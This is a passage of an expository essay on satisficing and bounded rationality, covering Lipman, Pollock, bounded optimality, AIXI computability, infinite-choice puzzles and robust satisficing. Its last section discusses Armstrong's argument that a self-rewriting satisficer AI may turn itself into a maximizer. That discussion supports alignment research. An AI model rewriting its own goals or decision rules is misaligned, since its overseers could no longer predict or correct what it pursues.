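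The economist Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress does end, in a sense. He imagines an agent who can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent has all the information he needs, but can't tell which option is better without a long calculation. He could guess, do the calculation, or buy a book of algorithms that might make it easier. He may be unsure about each of these options too, and there may be ways to reduce that uncertainty. Lipman keeps adding such options to his model and asks whether the list ever becomes complete, so that it includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about everything on it.

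Even infinitely many rounds of additions, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, generally do not complete the list. A procedure could use a calculation from each round in turn, and no single round would contain that procedure. Lipman proves that the list eventually stops growing if the rounds continue past infinity, in the way mathematicians count beyond the whole numbers. The agent then chooses the option on the complete list that looks best to him. Lipman concludes that economists can consistently describe people as having limited rationality and still choosing optimally, given how they see their options.

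Lipman's proof shows that a complete list exists but not how to construct it. The list is for the economist's model, so the agent doesn't have to think through it. Thorstad still doubts that such a model has much to do with the problems limited agents face, because each extra level of thinking about thinking takes much more effort than the last and soon brings little benefit. The main difficulty in applying Lipman's result to the necessity claim, though, is that he assumes agents choose what looks best to them. He asks what else could explain why someone sees one action as best and takes another. Weakness of will could explain it, so his result can't show that such choices never happen. But it does offer a consistent picture of severely limited agents who never make them.

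Philippe Mongin is less optimistic in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (2000). His example is a business that pays programmers to work out how much it should produce. The best output depends on the wage rate, and the programmers earn the same wage as everyone else. Their first calculation leaves out their own pay. A second calculation can include the cost of the first, but it also costs money, and no calculation automatically includes its own cost.

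Mongin then assumes that a rule costs more to use the more different decisions it can lead to. Suppose the best output is 100 units at a wage of $20 and 80 units at $25. A rule that covers both wages costs more than the rule "always produce 100", which gives the same result when the wage is $20. The business should therefore switch to "always produce 100" at $20 and to "always produce 80" at $25. But it then has a rule for choosing between rules, which also leads to different decisions at different wages, so the same reasoning applies to that rule. Mongin proves that under this assumption the regress never stabilizes unless the best output is the same at every wage.

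In this example, the business can keep producing 100 units at a wage of $20 however far the regress continues, even though its rule keeps changing. The example therefore doesn't show that the business has to accept a worse result. Mongin's more general point is that including the cost of a calculation can change which decision is best, and that there is always another cost to include.

Some defenders of optimizing reply that every way of making decisions leads to a regress. Mongin answers that a business could end the regress by optimizing up to some level and then sticking with the rule it has, though he admits that such a routine may be very inefficient. He also says that his case against optimizing is an argument, not an impossibility theorem. If he is right, a real agent has to stop deliberating at some point without having shown that this was the best time to stop, and without knowing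 what it may have lost by stopping then.

### Pollock's case against optimal plans

There may be no best plan for an agent to find, even if it has a good stopping rule. The philosopher John Pollock argues this in *Against Optimality* for agents that face the full complexity of the world, such as a rover exploring an unfamiliar planet.

He first argues that agents should choose plans, not single actions. Suppose an agent has to deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck built to carry one ton. Taking both at once could damage the springs but may still be better than any other single trip, so an agent that looked only for the best single action would overload the truck. If two trips would be better still, an agent that compared plans would make two trips.

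But plans can differ in how much they cover. For example, an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices, and going to office 1 has a higher expected value than going to office 2. Going to office 2 and then recharging the battery may be better than just going to office 1. Going to office 1 and then recharging is better still, but adding another useful errand would make a better plan. As long as there is something else worth doing, there is a better plan than any plan of limited scope, so a robot that insisted on an optimal plan would never adopt any plan.

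Pollock considers comparing only "universal plans", which cover everything an agent will do for the rest of its existence, so nobody can improve them by adding another task. But no real agent could find the best one. An agent that takes account of 300 yes-or-no facts about its situation has to prepare for 2^300 possible situations, or about 10^90. That is more than the number of elementary particles in the universe, which an estimate Pollock cites puts at 10^78.

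Even with numbers this large, an agent can sometimes find the best plan without examining every possibility, as another of Pollock's examples shows. A table holds 300 blocks, and each has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Every block removed earns $100, and every push costs $2. Half the blocks, on average, are greasy, and the arm removes a greasy block only one time in ten. The agent has 300 chances to push a button, and between pushes it can pay $1 to see which blocks are left. Each block may be greasy or not, and still on the table or not, so there are 2^600 possible states. Yet people quickly find the optimal plan, which is to push each button once and never look. A block that remains after one push must be greasy, so a second push would probably fail, and the agent should use each push on a new block. None of the planning programs that Pollock had surveyed could solve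 this problem.

Outside such cases, Pollock wants agents to keep improving what he calls a master plan, which combines all the plans they have adopted but not yet carried out. If M is the master plan and M′ is the plan after some change, it is rational to make the change when

EV(M′) > EV(M),

where EV is expected value. A robot truck that intends to refuel at one station and then learns of a cheaper one should drop the old plan and adopt the new one. The search for improvements never ends, and when the agent has to act, it follows the best plan it has found so far.

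Pollock's agent may never reach the best possible plan, but it replaces its plan as soon as it finds a better one. For this reason, as Pollock points out, it does not satisfice. Despite its title, *Against Optimality* therefore gives little support to the view that an agent must be able to choose less than the best.

### The best program for a machine

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, keep the idea of an optimum but look for it among programs instead of plans. Their example is chess on an ordinary personal computer. A perfectly rational player would always make the move with the best expected result, but no program can do this under tournament rules. A program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time.

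They suggest asking which program does best on the machine that is actually available. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every program l that the machine M can run.

E is the set of environments the agent might face, each with a probability. V is the expected utility when machine M runs program l in those environments. The utility function is the designer's, and the program doesn't have to store it. Only a finite number of different programs can fit in a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, so at least one must do best against a given group of chess opponents, even if nobody knows which.

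Bounded optimality is a reply to the regress as well as to Pollock. A bounded-optimal agent only has to run its program, not work out that the program is the best one. Earlier proposals required the agent to find the best sequence of calculations for each decision, and Russell and Subramanian object that this can be harder than the decision itself. But somebody still has to find the program, and their definition leaves out the work this takes, so the designer may face the same regress. Russell and Subramanian avoid this for some simple kinds of environment by giving efficient methods for finding the best program.

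In one of their illustrations, an agent has three procedures for making a decision, and a deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The quality of a procedure is the expected reward from following its advice. If the agent has no advice when the deadline comes, it gets nothing.

| Procedure | Quality | Running time | Chance of finishing in time | Expected reward |
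|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 80% | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 50% | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 30% | 0.21 |

The slow procedure gives the best advice, but an agent does worse relying on it than on the medium procedure. Running all three in order of speed and following the best advice received before the deadline also earns 0.25, and no other combination earns more. If there is no deadline but every second reduces the payoff by a fixed amount, the best program uses the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its running time. The same reasoning applies in the search for an offer.

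Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine has to sort or reject each one before the next arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks, of which the slower ones were more accurate. The best program ran several networks in turn, starting with a quick one so that it would have an answer if the next letter came early. With about six letters arriving per minute, this program did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware.

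Such a machine will misread some letters that a slower network would have read correctly. It often scores lower on the designer's utility function than it would have by sending the letter to the right bin, which was physically possible. But when time runs out, it uses the answer from the best network that has finished. Its limits can keep it from finding a better answer, but they never make it discard one it has.

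### Telling two options apart

An agent may find it hard to tell which of the answers it already has is best. Suppose it can calculate the values of two actions to as many decimal places as it likes, and every digit so far is the same. If one action is better, the agent will eventually find out, but if the two are exactly equal, it could calculate forever without learning this.

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) used a scale of difficulty called the arithmetical hierarchy to work out how much this problem matters for AIXI and related agents. Computable problems are at the bottom of the scale, and a program can produce their answers and stop. "Limit computable" problems are one level up. For these, a program can produce guesses that approach the answer, although nobody may be able to tell when a guess is close enough. An ordinary computer can't solve anything above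 that level, even in this weaker sense.

An agent needs to know the value of each action before it can choose the best one. Leike and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists that is at most one level harder to compute than these values. The extra level comes from having to recognize exact ties. An ε-optimal policy, which always stays within a small margin ε of the best achievable value, doesn't need the extra level. The agent calculates each action's value to within half of ε and takes the action with the highest estimate.

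Accepting a policy that is within a small margin, epsilon, of optimal can make the difference between having a usable program and not having one. For an agent that knows its environment, an optimal policy is limit computable, while an epsilon-optimal policy is computable, provided that the environment never ends and the agent's weighting of future rewards is computable. AIXI doesn't know its environment, which makes its policy harder to compute. With a suitable definition of value, an epsilon-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, and the exact version is at most one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

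Leike and Hutter also prove that no program can compute AIXI exactly. If one could, an environment could run the same program to predict AIXI's actions. It would give no reward as long as the agent acted as predicted, and full reward forever after the agent did anything else. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from the predicted actions, but would still give some weight to the possibility that it was in this environment, so at some point it would prefer to do something else. The program would then have predicted the wrong action, so it can't have been computing AIXI's choices.

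Accepting slightly less than the best doesn't always make a policy computable. For some reference machines, no program can compute a policy whose value is within one ninth of AIXI's best achievable value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These results support the argument from scarcity better than any estimate of computing power could, because they will hold however fast computers become. Any agent that is a computer program must, in some situation, act differently from what is best according to AIXI's beliefs. But the program can't always work out what AIXI would do, so it isn't necessarily rejecting an action it knows to be better. The epsilon-optimal agent doesn't do that either, since it takes the action that looks best when it stops calculating, without knowing whether another is slightly better.

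### Missing a better option and turning one down

Suppose an agent has time to examine and value only 50 of its million options. Finding the highest-valued one then takes 49 comparisons, which is usually very little work next to examining the options. A lack of time explains why the agent looked at only 50, but not why it would take the second best of them. Every general agent in the physical world will often end up with less than the best outcome it could have had, but that doesn't mean it must be able to choose less when it knows that more is available.

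An agent might save effort by not assigning values to its options at all. Thorstad describes someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants to pay less than $150, stay within five miles and have at least three stars and a continental breakfast, and she takes the first room that meets these conditions. She passes up an excellent $100 room with a good rewards programme because it is six miles away, and books a barely satisfactory room near the top of her price range. She would probably change her mind if she saw the two side by side. Yet her method may have been sensible, since it saved her the effort of weighing every feature of every room.

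Whether she chose less than the best depends on which ranking counts as hers. If it is the ranking she would give after thinking it over, she looked at a better room and turned it down. But when she booked, she had no such ranking and knew only that one room met her conditions and the other didn't.

If the considered ranking is the right one, limits on computation do lead capable agents to reject better options that they can plainly see. Thorstad also explains why a sensible agent would not try to eliminate such mistakes. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. They could avoid errors like this by checking every quick answer, but that would take so much time and effort that it is better to let some mistakes through.

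On this reading, something close to the necessity claim is true of any agent that has to rely on shortcuts. But the ability it describes is only the ability to make mistakes, which the agent would correct if someone pointed them out. Limits on computation don't require an agent to make nine paperclips when it knows it could make thirty and would prefer to. They also affect an agent less as thinking and searching become easier. If the cost of inspecting an offer falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the agent that was content with 0.8 should hold out for 0.9.

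## Can it be rational to take less than the best?

Limits on computation can stop an agent from finding the best option. Some decision problems have no best option, so even an agent that had unlimited computation and knew all its options would end up with less than it could have had.

### The wine and the apple

In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), the philosopher David Schmidtz retells a well-known example that Pollock published in 1983. You are immortal and own a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves so steadily and quickly that, all things considered, you would always be better off waiting another day to drink it. So there is no best day to drink it, but if you always wait for a better one, you will never drink the wine.

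In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, the philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a similar case with a much greater loss. God offers a man two days in Heaven, followed by Purgatory forever, if he first spends a day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as pleasant as a day in Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, and he accepts again. God repeats the offer every evening, the man always accepts, and he spends eternity in Hell.

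Their main puzzle is Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take whichever pieces she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden. If she takes only finitely many, she may stay. Either way, she eats what she has taken. Eve cares most about staying in the Garden, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Satan reasons with her as follows:

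1. Think only about piece 1. Of the other pieces, you will take either finitely many or infinitely many.
2. If you take finitely many others, adding piece 1 gets you more apple and no penalty.
3. If you take infinitely many others, you will have to leave anyway, and piece 1 is some consolation.
4. So you do better to take piece 1, whatever you do about the rest.
5. The same is true of every other piece, so you should take them all.

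Eve takes them all and has to leave.

If Eve must make the whole decision at once, the mistake is in the last step. That step would be sound if there were only finitely many pieces and no penalty for taking them all. Some selection would then be best, and it would include piece 1, because adding piece 1 would improve any selection without it. With infinitely many pieces, there may be no best selection, and here there is none, because taking infinitely many pieces is worse than taking none, and one more piece improves any finite selection. If piece 1 is half the apple, piece 2 a quarter and so on, the first ten pieces give Eve 1,023/1,024 of the apple, but the first eleven give her more.

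### The nearest thing to a proof

Cases like these support a short argument for the necessity claim:

1. An agent's own utility function ranks each of its options above the one before: U(a₁) < U(a₂) < U(a₃) and so on without end. Doing nothing ranks below them all.
2. Whatever happens, the agent takes one of these options or does nothing.
3. If it takes option aₙ, then aₙ₊₁ was available and ranks higher. If it does nothing, every other option ranks higher.
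4. Its choice is therefore sub-maximal.

An agent that can act in every possible decision problem must therefore sometimes choose an option while preferring another. If general intelligence requires this ability, every generally intelligent agent can choose less than the best.

The argument is valid, but it establishes very little. It applies equally to a machine that picks options by rolling dice, so the ability has nothing to do with intelligence. It also doesn't show that a general agent can turn down the best option when there is one. An agent could follow the rule "take the best option if there is one, and otherwise take option number one million". It would choose sub-maximally when offered the wine but strictly maximize in every problem that has a maximum. The argument does show that "pick an option with the highest expected utility" is an incomplete instruction for an agent that has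 to cope with every conceivable problem.

### Can the argument be avoided?

One reply is that real agents only have finitely many options, and every finite set of options has a best member, or several that tie. If a genie grants you as many years of life as you can write in 100 digits, the best answer is 100 nines. Arntzenius and colleagues call a ban on infinite sets of options a "craven line of retreat", acceptable only as a last resort, because it seems ad hoc. That is a fair complaint about a theory meant to cover every possible decision. It is a weaker defense of the claim that a generally intelligent agent must be able to choose less than the best, because that claim is usually about agents that someone could meet or build. If no such agent ever faces infinitely many options, the argument from infinite options doesn't show that it must have this ability.

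Even when utility has a ceiling, there may be no best option. The button worth 1 − 1/n on day n has a ceiling of 1, yet no day is best for pressing it. The ceiling does limit what you can lose. If you press on day one million, you miss out on only a millionth, and by waiting longer you can get as close to the ceiling as you like. But suppose God lets you live any finite number of years you choose, and every extra year is worth as much as the last. Utility then has no ceiling. In this case, Arntzenius and colleagues only rank the choices and don't ask which is rational. On their ranking, someone who asks for two years acts better than someone who asks for one.

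Discounting, or giving less weight to what comes later, sometimes restores a best option. Suppose the wine's quality on day n is n, and each day's delay reduces the value of drinking it by 1%. Drinking on day n is then worth n × 0.99ⁿ, which is highest on days 99 and 100, so you should drink on one of those days. A 1% chance each day that the bottle breaks would have the same effect. But if the wine improves by 2% a day, waiting is always worthwhile, because 1.02 × 0.99 is more than 1. Pollock's wine improves fast enough to outweigh any impatience, since waiting leaves you better off "all things considered". Discounting also makes no difference when Eve chooses all her pieces at once, because she isn't waiting for anything.

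These cases may also be dilemmas in which nobody can choose rationally, a view that the philosopher Chris Tucker attributes to Roy Sorensen in *How to Think About Satisficing*. In Tucker's example, a genie offers you any degree of well-being you name. On Sorensen's view, your choice is bound to be irrational because there is no best option. In an earlier paper, *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, Tucker replies that if you want your life to go as well as possible, the best way to pursue that aim is to name some very high degree, which is certainly better than sending the genie away. Schmidtz makes a similar point about the wine. Someone who drinks it on New Year's Eve can't justify choosing that day over the next, but can justify choosing some day, because the only alternative was never to drink it.

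Tucker and Schmidtz seem right that some choices here are sensible. But even if Sorensen is right and the agent would be irrational whatever it did, the argument for the necessity claim holds, because the agent still takes an option it ranks below another.

### Eve decides one piece at a time

Suppose instead that Eve decides about piece 1, then about piece 2, and so on, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can bind herself at the start to a plan, such as taking the first million pieces and no others, she is back in the earlier problem, where many plans are good but none is best.

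Suppose she can't bind herself, and she is sure that her choice about one piece won't affect her choices about later ones. Then at every step she does better to take the piece. She may intend to stop after a million pieces, but when the next one comes, she has as good a reason to take it as she had to take the others. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden.

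Even a little unreliability would ruin a plan by Eve to stop taking pieces. James Dreier is credited with observing that if she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

This version makes a better case for the ability to choose less, because each of Eve's decisions has a best option, which is to take the piece. To stay in the Garden, she has to turn down the better option infinitely many times, and an agent unable to do that would lose what it cares about most. But the case depends on infinitely many decisions, because if Satan had cut the apple into a trillion pieces, Eve could safely take them all.

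Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve suffers because she can't bind herself, and that this inability is not a failure of rationality. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that a decision rule that leads agents to disaster isn't excused just because it does so only to those who can't bind themselves. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that agents in such cases are vulnerable to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect. If Meacham is right, Eve's expulsion may count against the rule of always taking the better option, but it wouldn't follow that an agent must be able to break that rule to be intelligent.

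### Slote's moderate people

The philosopher Michael Slote argues in *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) that it can be rational to choose less than the best option even when there are finitely many options, the agent fully knows and has ranked them all, and the best one is freely available.

One of Slote's examples is a man who is moving and has to sell his house. He wants a good price, not the best he could get. When a suitable offer comes in, he accepts it immediately, even though he could wait a few days for a higher one at no cost or risk. He isn't anxious about losing the buyer, and he doesn't find money matters unpleasant. Slote says the man may simply be "moderate or modest in what he wants or needs". Another example is a woman who wants to be a really fine lawyer like her mother, but doesn't want to be as good a lawyer as she possibly can. She doesn't have to believe that too much devotion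 to the law would damage the rest of her life. Slote also discusses people who turn down a snack that would do them some good.

He adds that people who always try to get the most out of a situation have worries that more casual people avoid. Schmidtz agrees, but thinks this counts only against trying to get the most out of each part of life separately. Someone who wants her life as a whole to go as well as possible will often settle for a satisfactory house or brand of toothpaste, because her time is better spent on other things than on more searching. She is still maximizing, because she accepts less in one area to get more overall.

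Schmidtz tests Slote's view with a case where you don't have to search for a better option. You are selling your house, and two offers arrive at the same time, one for $200,000 and one for $210,000. Both are satisfactory, and you prefer the larger one. You can't justify taking $200,000 by saying that it is satisfactory, because $210,000 is satisfactory too. You have no reason to take the lower offer instead, and whatever makes the higher one better is a reason to take it. Schmidtz notes that Philip Pettit had already made this last point.

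Slote answers that rational people don't always need a reason for choosing one thing over another. A woman may grab a blouse from her closet without being able to say why she took that one and not the one next to it. Schmidtz accepts that she may be rational, particularly if she is late for a train, since she has a good reason to let impulse decide. But he thinks that what people do for no reason is not itself rational, and that deliberately choosing the worse option is irrational.

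Schmidtz also doubts that Slote's house seller is as easy to imagine as he seems. In a real market, someone who turns down a satisfactory offer may never get another as good. Most of us think it sensible to accept, but Schmidtz suspects we think so because of that risk. If so, we can't assume the risk away and still rely on our sense that the seller is reasonable.

Schmidtz suggests several reasons for the lawyer's limited ambition. She may want time for her children. Becoming as good as her mother is a more concrete goal than becoming the best lawyer she can be, so she may know better how to pursue it, and it may be a step towards a higher goal. Or she may like moderation for its own sake. These are good reasons, but each makes her choice an ordinary attempt to get what she wants most. If she values moderation for itself, a moderately successful career may have higher utility for her than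 a brilliant one. Slote needs a case in which she prefers the brilliant career after counting everything, could have it without giving anything up, and still sensibly chooses the moderate one. It is hard to describe such a case without making her choice look pointless.

### Making things worse on purpose

A similar dispute has taken place in ethics. Consequentialists hold that an act is right or wrong because of how good its consequences are. Many of them say that we must always bring about the best outcome we can, which can demand enormous sacrifices. Satisficing consequentialists try to make morality less demanding by requiring only an outcome that is good enough.

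Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulates several versions of this view and objects that every one of them permits people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose rescuers are about to save ten people without your help, and an outcome is good enough if at least nine survive. A simple threshold, which was supposed to excuse you from heroic effort, would also permit you to go out of your way to stop the tenth rescue. The satisficer that lets someone swap its 12 paperclips for 9 has the same flaw.

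Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, says that philosophers have widely rejected the theory for more than twenty years. Richard Yetter Chappell has tried to repair it by limiting how much willpower morality can demand, while requiring people to do at least as much good as they could with the effort they actually make. This would rule out stopping the rescue, since you could do more good with no effort at all. Slater remains unconvinced. Even if the repair works, it defends only people who do less than the best because doing more would be too hard.

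### Does choosing less need a competing reason?

Tucker builds his account of the debate on this difference. He describes two people, Mary and Suzy, who both know exactly what their options are and how they rank. Mary wants as much of some good as she can get, but takes less because of a competing consideration, such as that the best option might violate someone's rights. Tucker calls this motivated submaximization. Suzy aims only to get enough of the good, and takes less than she could because it is enough. Tucker reserves "satisficing" for choices like hers.

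Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan had raised the possibility that someone might find she gets the most out of life by making a habit of aiming only for enough. She isn't satisficing by Tucker's strict definition, because her habit serves a further aim of getting the most.

Tucker lists four familiar kinds of competing consideration:

- There is no best option, as with the wine.
- The agent has a special tie to certain people, such as her family, and the option that is best for everyone together is not the best for them.
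- The options involve different goods that nobody can weigh against each other.
- Some moral rule, such as a ban on violating rights, excludes the best option.

Many philosophers accept that considerations like these can justify taking less than the best. Tucker thinks that nearly all supposed defences of satisficing, including Slote's, are defences of something like motivated submaximization.

Most of these choices are not clearly sub-maximal on a utility function that counts everything the agent cares about. A mother who puts her children before strangers takes less than the best for everyone, but may get what matters most to her. If two goods can't be weighed against each other, there may be no overall ranking by which an agent's choice falls short, and she can choose an option that is maximal in Sen's sense. Tucker would object to counting everything as part of an option's value. Someone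 may believe that torturing a prisoner would lead to the better outcome, and refuse because torture is wrong. Her refusal is sub-maximal if her utility function covers only how good the outcomes are, but not if it also covers how she brings them about. If there is always a better option, though, every choice is sub-maximal, however much the function covers.

Tucker also defends Suzy, though only against the claim that she must be wrong. Her critics say that if one option is better than another, you have a reason to choose it, and that you may ignore this reason only if something competes with it. Tucker accepts that you have a reason but argues that only some reasons require a choice unless something outweighs them. If an operation would cause you great pain, for example, you shouldn't have it without a good enough reason, such as saving your life. Other reasons may only justify a choice.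 The pleasure of a snack can make it sensible to eat it without making it a mistake not to.

Tucker then suggests how this could make satisficing rational. While you are badly off, the fact that an option is better requires you to take it, other things being equal. Once you are doing well enough, that fact justifies taking the option but doesn't require it. If you can have either 9 million units of well-being or 9 million and one, on this view you may take the smaller amount, because 9 million units is an excellent reason to choose anything. Tucker gives the same answer to Bradley's complaint that there is no reason not to do what is best. The 9 million units are a reason to take the smaller amount, but they don't count against the larger amount, which includes them.

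Schmidtz asks why anyone who prefers the larger of two house offers would take the smaller, and his challenge still seems fair. Tucker's suggestion explains why such a choice might be permissible, but not why anyone would make it. He doesn't claim to have shown that satisficing is ever rational, and he describes the result as a kind of stalemate, with no good arguments on either side. Even if Suzy were right, that wouldn't support the necessity claim, because on Tucker's suggestion, taking the better option is always justified unless something competes with it. An agent that never settled for less would therefore not be making a mistake.

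Philosophers of religion debate the same question about an agent with no limits. Some atheists argue that God would have created the best possible world, and that this world plainly isn't it. Robert Adams replied that God might choose a lesser world out of grace towards its creatures. Kraay (2021), in *Is motivated submaximization good enough for God?*, recalls having argued that some prominent replies to atheists depend on God's satisficing, and that nobody had shown this idea to be coherent or proper. In his paper on religion, Tucker agrees that satisficing would be hard to defend, but thinks Adams needs only a competing reason, which grace provides.

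### Good enough in as many futures as possible

All these arguments assume that the agent can rank its options. Often it can't, because it doesn't know how likely each outcome is. Researchers call this "deep uncertainty" when people can list several possibilities but can't say which are more likely, or know only that they don't know. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, argue that trying to maximize utility in such conditions may be self-deceptive. They recommend "robust satisficing", which means deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

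Imagine a farmer who needs 50 tonnes of grain and has no idea which of five kinds of weather to expect. Her harvest, in tonnes, would be:

| Crop | Very dry | Dry | Normal | Wet | Very wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 10 | 30 | 70 | 120 | 140 |
| Wheat | 40 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 55 |

Maize gives her enough in three of the five kinds of weather and wheat in four, so a robust satisficer plants wheat. Someone who treated all five as equally likely and wanted the largest average harvest would plant maize, which averages 74 tonnes compared with 55 for wheat.

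The farmer is still maximizing something, even though she appears to settle for less. Schwartz and colleagues say that robust satisficing "aims to maximize the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome". She may also be maximizing expected utility. If she counts the five kinds of weather equally, she chooses as though each had a probability of 20% and she cared only about reaching 50 tonnes, which wheat does with a probability of 80% and maize with 60%. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise the general worry that a measure of robustness looks very much like a measure of probability, which people are supposed to lack under deep uncertainty. They think there may be an answer. Ben-Haim (2016), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, presents "proxy theorems" about when choosing the more robust option is also a good bet.

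The answer also depends on what counts as satisfactory. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which Robalino and Lempert used a computer model to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 scenarios, each a plausible combination of assumptions about the future. For each policy in each scenario, Robalino and Lempert calculated the "regret", meaning how much worse the policy did than the best of the three. They counted a policy as robust if its regret was low across the scenarios. This method would give the farmer a different answer. If she accepts a shortfall of up to 30 tonnes from the better crop, maize is satisfactory in all five kinds of weather. Wheat is satisfactory in only three, because it falls 55 tonnes short in wet weather and 85 in very wet weather.

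Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should look for options that are good enough in many futures instead of choosing the best option in some other way that takes account of uncertainty. They find a possible answer in approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. In the analogy, the possible futures are the voters and the policies are the candidates. This may help explain why it makes sense to ask only whether a policy is acceptable in each future. But the candidate with the most votes wins, so a robust satisficer who follows the analogy all the way maximizes the number of futures in which things go well enough.

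Such a person could knowingly take less than the best in one situation. Suppose the farmer can also buy an improved wheat that costs the same and yields 5 tonnes more in every kind of weather. Both kinds of wheat give her at least 50 tonnes in the same four kinds of weather, so they are equally robust by her original standard, and she may plant either under the rule of robust satisficing. If she wants as much grain as she can get, she can tell that the improved wheat is better without using probabilities. If she plants the ordinary wheat anyway, the fact that it is good enough does not explain her choice, just as it did not explain the choice of the seller who took $200,000.

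## Would an agent that settles for enough stay that way?

A farmer who plants the ordinary wheat can't easily change how she makes decisions, but a machine might be able to edit its own program or build another machine to take over its work. Such a machine could keep or replace its rule of settling for enough. An agent is reflectively stable if it has no reason, by its own standards, to replace its way of choosing. A maximizer usually has no such reason, because a successor that chose differently would tend to get it less of what it wants. A satisficer's standards are looser, so they may permit changes that a maximizer would refuse.

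### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer that can rewrite itself has a very easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. If U is the satisficer's utility function, his argument starts from the inequality

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an otherwise identical agent that satisfices U).

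When the two agents face the same decisions, the satisficer sometimes takes an option with lower expected utility than the maximizer's choice, but never one with higher expected utility. If a satisficer with a threshold of 9 picked at random from the four paperclip options, worth 9, 9, 15 and 12, it would average 11.25, while a maximizer would get 15. The one exception Armstrong allows is that other agents might punish an agent specifically for being a maximizer.

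A satisficer that has found a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold could carry it out as it is, or turn itself into a maximizer that would then do the work. For a machine that regularly improves its own code, rewriting itself may be simpler. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless there are exceedingly good rules against their becoming maximizers.

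The inequality alone doesn't give the satisficer a reason to change. Averages of 15 and 11.25 are both above 9, and this agent's rule ignores differences above 9. But the rule never forbids the change either, because if staying a satisficer is good enough, becoming a maximizer is too. Armstrong makes this point in a later post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, where he observes that maximizing is compatible with satisficing but not the other way round.

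A satisficer could turn into a maximizer over time, because it may find that change acceptable, and once it has changed it will normally refuse to change back. Suppose a satisficer often has the option to rewrite itself, and each time there is a 1% chance that it picks "become a maximizer" from its acceptable options. After 300 such occasions, the chance that it is still a satisficer is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

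### Sally on the game show

BruceyB, a reader of Armstrong's post, gave an example in which a satisficer has to change. Sally the Satisficer, who counts paperclips and has a threshold of 9, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

Before the toss, Sally works out what she can expect:

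- If she stays a satisficer and wins, she will accept the 9, because it meets her threshold. Her expected prize is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.
- If she becomes a maximizer and wins, she will hold out for the 10. Her expected prize is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Only the change meets her threshold, so she rewrites herself. Being a satisficer that only sometimes refuses a passable offer wouldn't be enough. If she turns down the 9 with probability q, her expected prize is 8.5 + q/2, which reaches 9 only when q is 1.

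Sally runs into trouble because, once she has won, she judges the offer of 9 as if she had never been at risk of losing. Another reader pointed out that an agent that chose a strategy for the whole show at the start, and then followed it, would not need to rewrite itself. It would choose to refuse the 9, because that strategy is worth 9 and accepting is worth only 8.5. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would already behave like a maximizer in many situations. He added that if it couldn't be sure of working out all the right strategies in advance, it might turn itself into a maximizer as a precaution. Someone replied that this agent would still be closer to a satisficer, because it can take any strategy that is good enough. If the losing prize were 9 paperclips, accepting would be worth 9 and refusing 9.5, and Sally could do either.

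The example also gives Sally only two options, keeping her current rule or becoming a maximizer. She could instead raise her threshold to 10 for the rest of the show, as Simon's model allows. She would then refuse the 9, her expected prize would be 9, and she would still be a satisficer. So a satisficer can have a good reason to change its rule without having a reason to become a maximizer. Becoming a maximizer still has the advantage of working on every show of this kind, including those Sally can't foresee.

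### An agent that already has enough

Sally becomes a maximizer because she would otherwise fall short of her threshold. One reader asked why a satisficer would bother if it expected to reach its threshold anyway. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not. If staying a satisficer were always enough, he said, the agent would be content to remain one forever and would never get anything done.

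An agent with no paperclips has to act, and either becoming a maximizer or making ten paperclips would be enough. The satisficer in Armstrong's own example makes ten paperclips and stops once it is 90% sure that it has succeeded. An agent that thinks of making ten paperclips first has no reason to look for another plan, so Armstrong's conclusion depends on the order in which the agent considers its options.

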